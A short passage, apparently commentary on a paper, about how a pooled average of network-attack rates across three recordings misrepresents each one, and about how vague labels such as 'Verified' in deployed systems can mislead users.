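One of the paper's own results shows why interpretation needs separate attention. In the test data from three recordings of network traffic, attacks made up 15.8%, 3.5% and 0.2% of the records. Pooling the recordings gives 6.5%, a correct average that represents none of the three. Earlier versions of the paper interpreted the pooled result in a way that Youssef has since withdrawn, although the measurement is the same.

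Labels in a deployed system can be equally misleading. For example, EG-VAR can label a proof "Verified" when the proof is valid but the question was translated wrongly. For the 60 overdue items, "matches the project database at 09:00" is a better label than "verified" because it shows the user what the program compared. A link to the database's definition of "overdue" would also show that the count includes finished and cancelled items.
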